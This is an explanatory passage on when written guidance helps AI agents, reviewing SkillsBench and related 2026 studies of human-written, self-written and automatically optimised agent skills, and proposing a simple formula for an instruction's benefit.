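If guidance helps a model only by getting it to use what it has already learned, the model should be able to write that guidance itself. Studies of skills test this. A skill is a folder of written guidance for one type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material, that an agent can open as needed.

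Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, collected 87 tasks with skills written by people and tried them on 18 combinations of a model and an agent program. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. A skill could describe how to do a type of task but not give away the solution to a particular one. On three combinations, the agents also had to write their own skills before starting:

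| Agent and model | No skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The human-written skills evidently contained something that the models couldn't produce when asked. But the drop with self-written skills has several causes. Some of the skills contained confident mistakes, as you would expect if the models lacked the knowledge. In other cases, the agent never opened the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

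Human-written skills probably help less on ordinary tasks than in the study by Li and colleagues, who rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The study also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

Skills helped most in natural science, where success rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and least in mathematics, where it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Li and colleagues think this is because pretraining covers mathematics and programming better than specialised scientific procedures. Finance fits this explanation less well. Agents there started at 19.1%, but skills removed only 18% of their failures, the same share as in mathematics and far below the 50% in natural science. A low starting score may reflect missing knowledge, but it can also have other causes.

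Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when the agent's usual approach would have worked. Outside a benchmark, agents also have to find the right guidance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks substantially when agents have to decide which skills to open from a set that includes irrelevant ones.

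*Skill^∞* (2026), a newer method, shows that good skills don't have to come from people. It starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with its skills, 56.4% with human-written ones, 45.5% with none, and 42.9% with skills that the model simply wrote for itself. If the method learns from the results of earlier attempts, as automatic optimisation usually does, those results gave it information that a model writing from memory doesn't have.

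Documents are another outside source. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that in SkillsBench the model writes its own skills after seeing the task, and separately tests skills that a model distils from documents or code before it sees any task. These distilled skills are also written by a model, but they can contain facts that were never in its parameters.

### When the missing information helps

All these cases support a simple rule. An instruction can add information only if the right answer depends on something that the model can't get from its parameters, the input or anything else it can consult. How much the instruction then helps is roughly

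A(τ, s) − A(s) = m × u − d,

where m is the share of tasks that the model fails because it lacks the information, u is the share of those that it gets right once it has the instruction, and d is the share of all tasks that the instruction spoils.

In CL-bench, m is close to 1, since almost every task fails without the context. GPT-5.1's gain of about 23 points is therefore an estimate of u, so supplying the information solved less than a quarter of the tasks. In Khatri's coding tasks, m was probably small because the agents mostly failed at the programming, so even a perfectly usable file could have added little. The grammar book made Guarani translation worse, so d outweighed any benefit from the book.

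The rule has exceptions. Missing information may not help if the model can't use it, as with the pages of Kalamang grammar or an instruction whose wording the model didn't learn to connect with the task in pretraining. Information the model already has can still help if the model doesn't retrieve it without a reminder.

Instructions are most likely to help when they give short, explicit rules that nobody could guess. For example, a haulage firm can say in one sentence that all its quoted times assume a loaded lorry, and a model that can already estimate driving times should have little trouble applying that rule.
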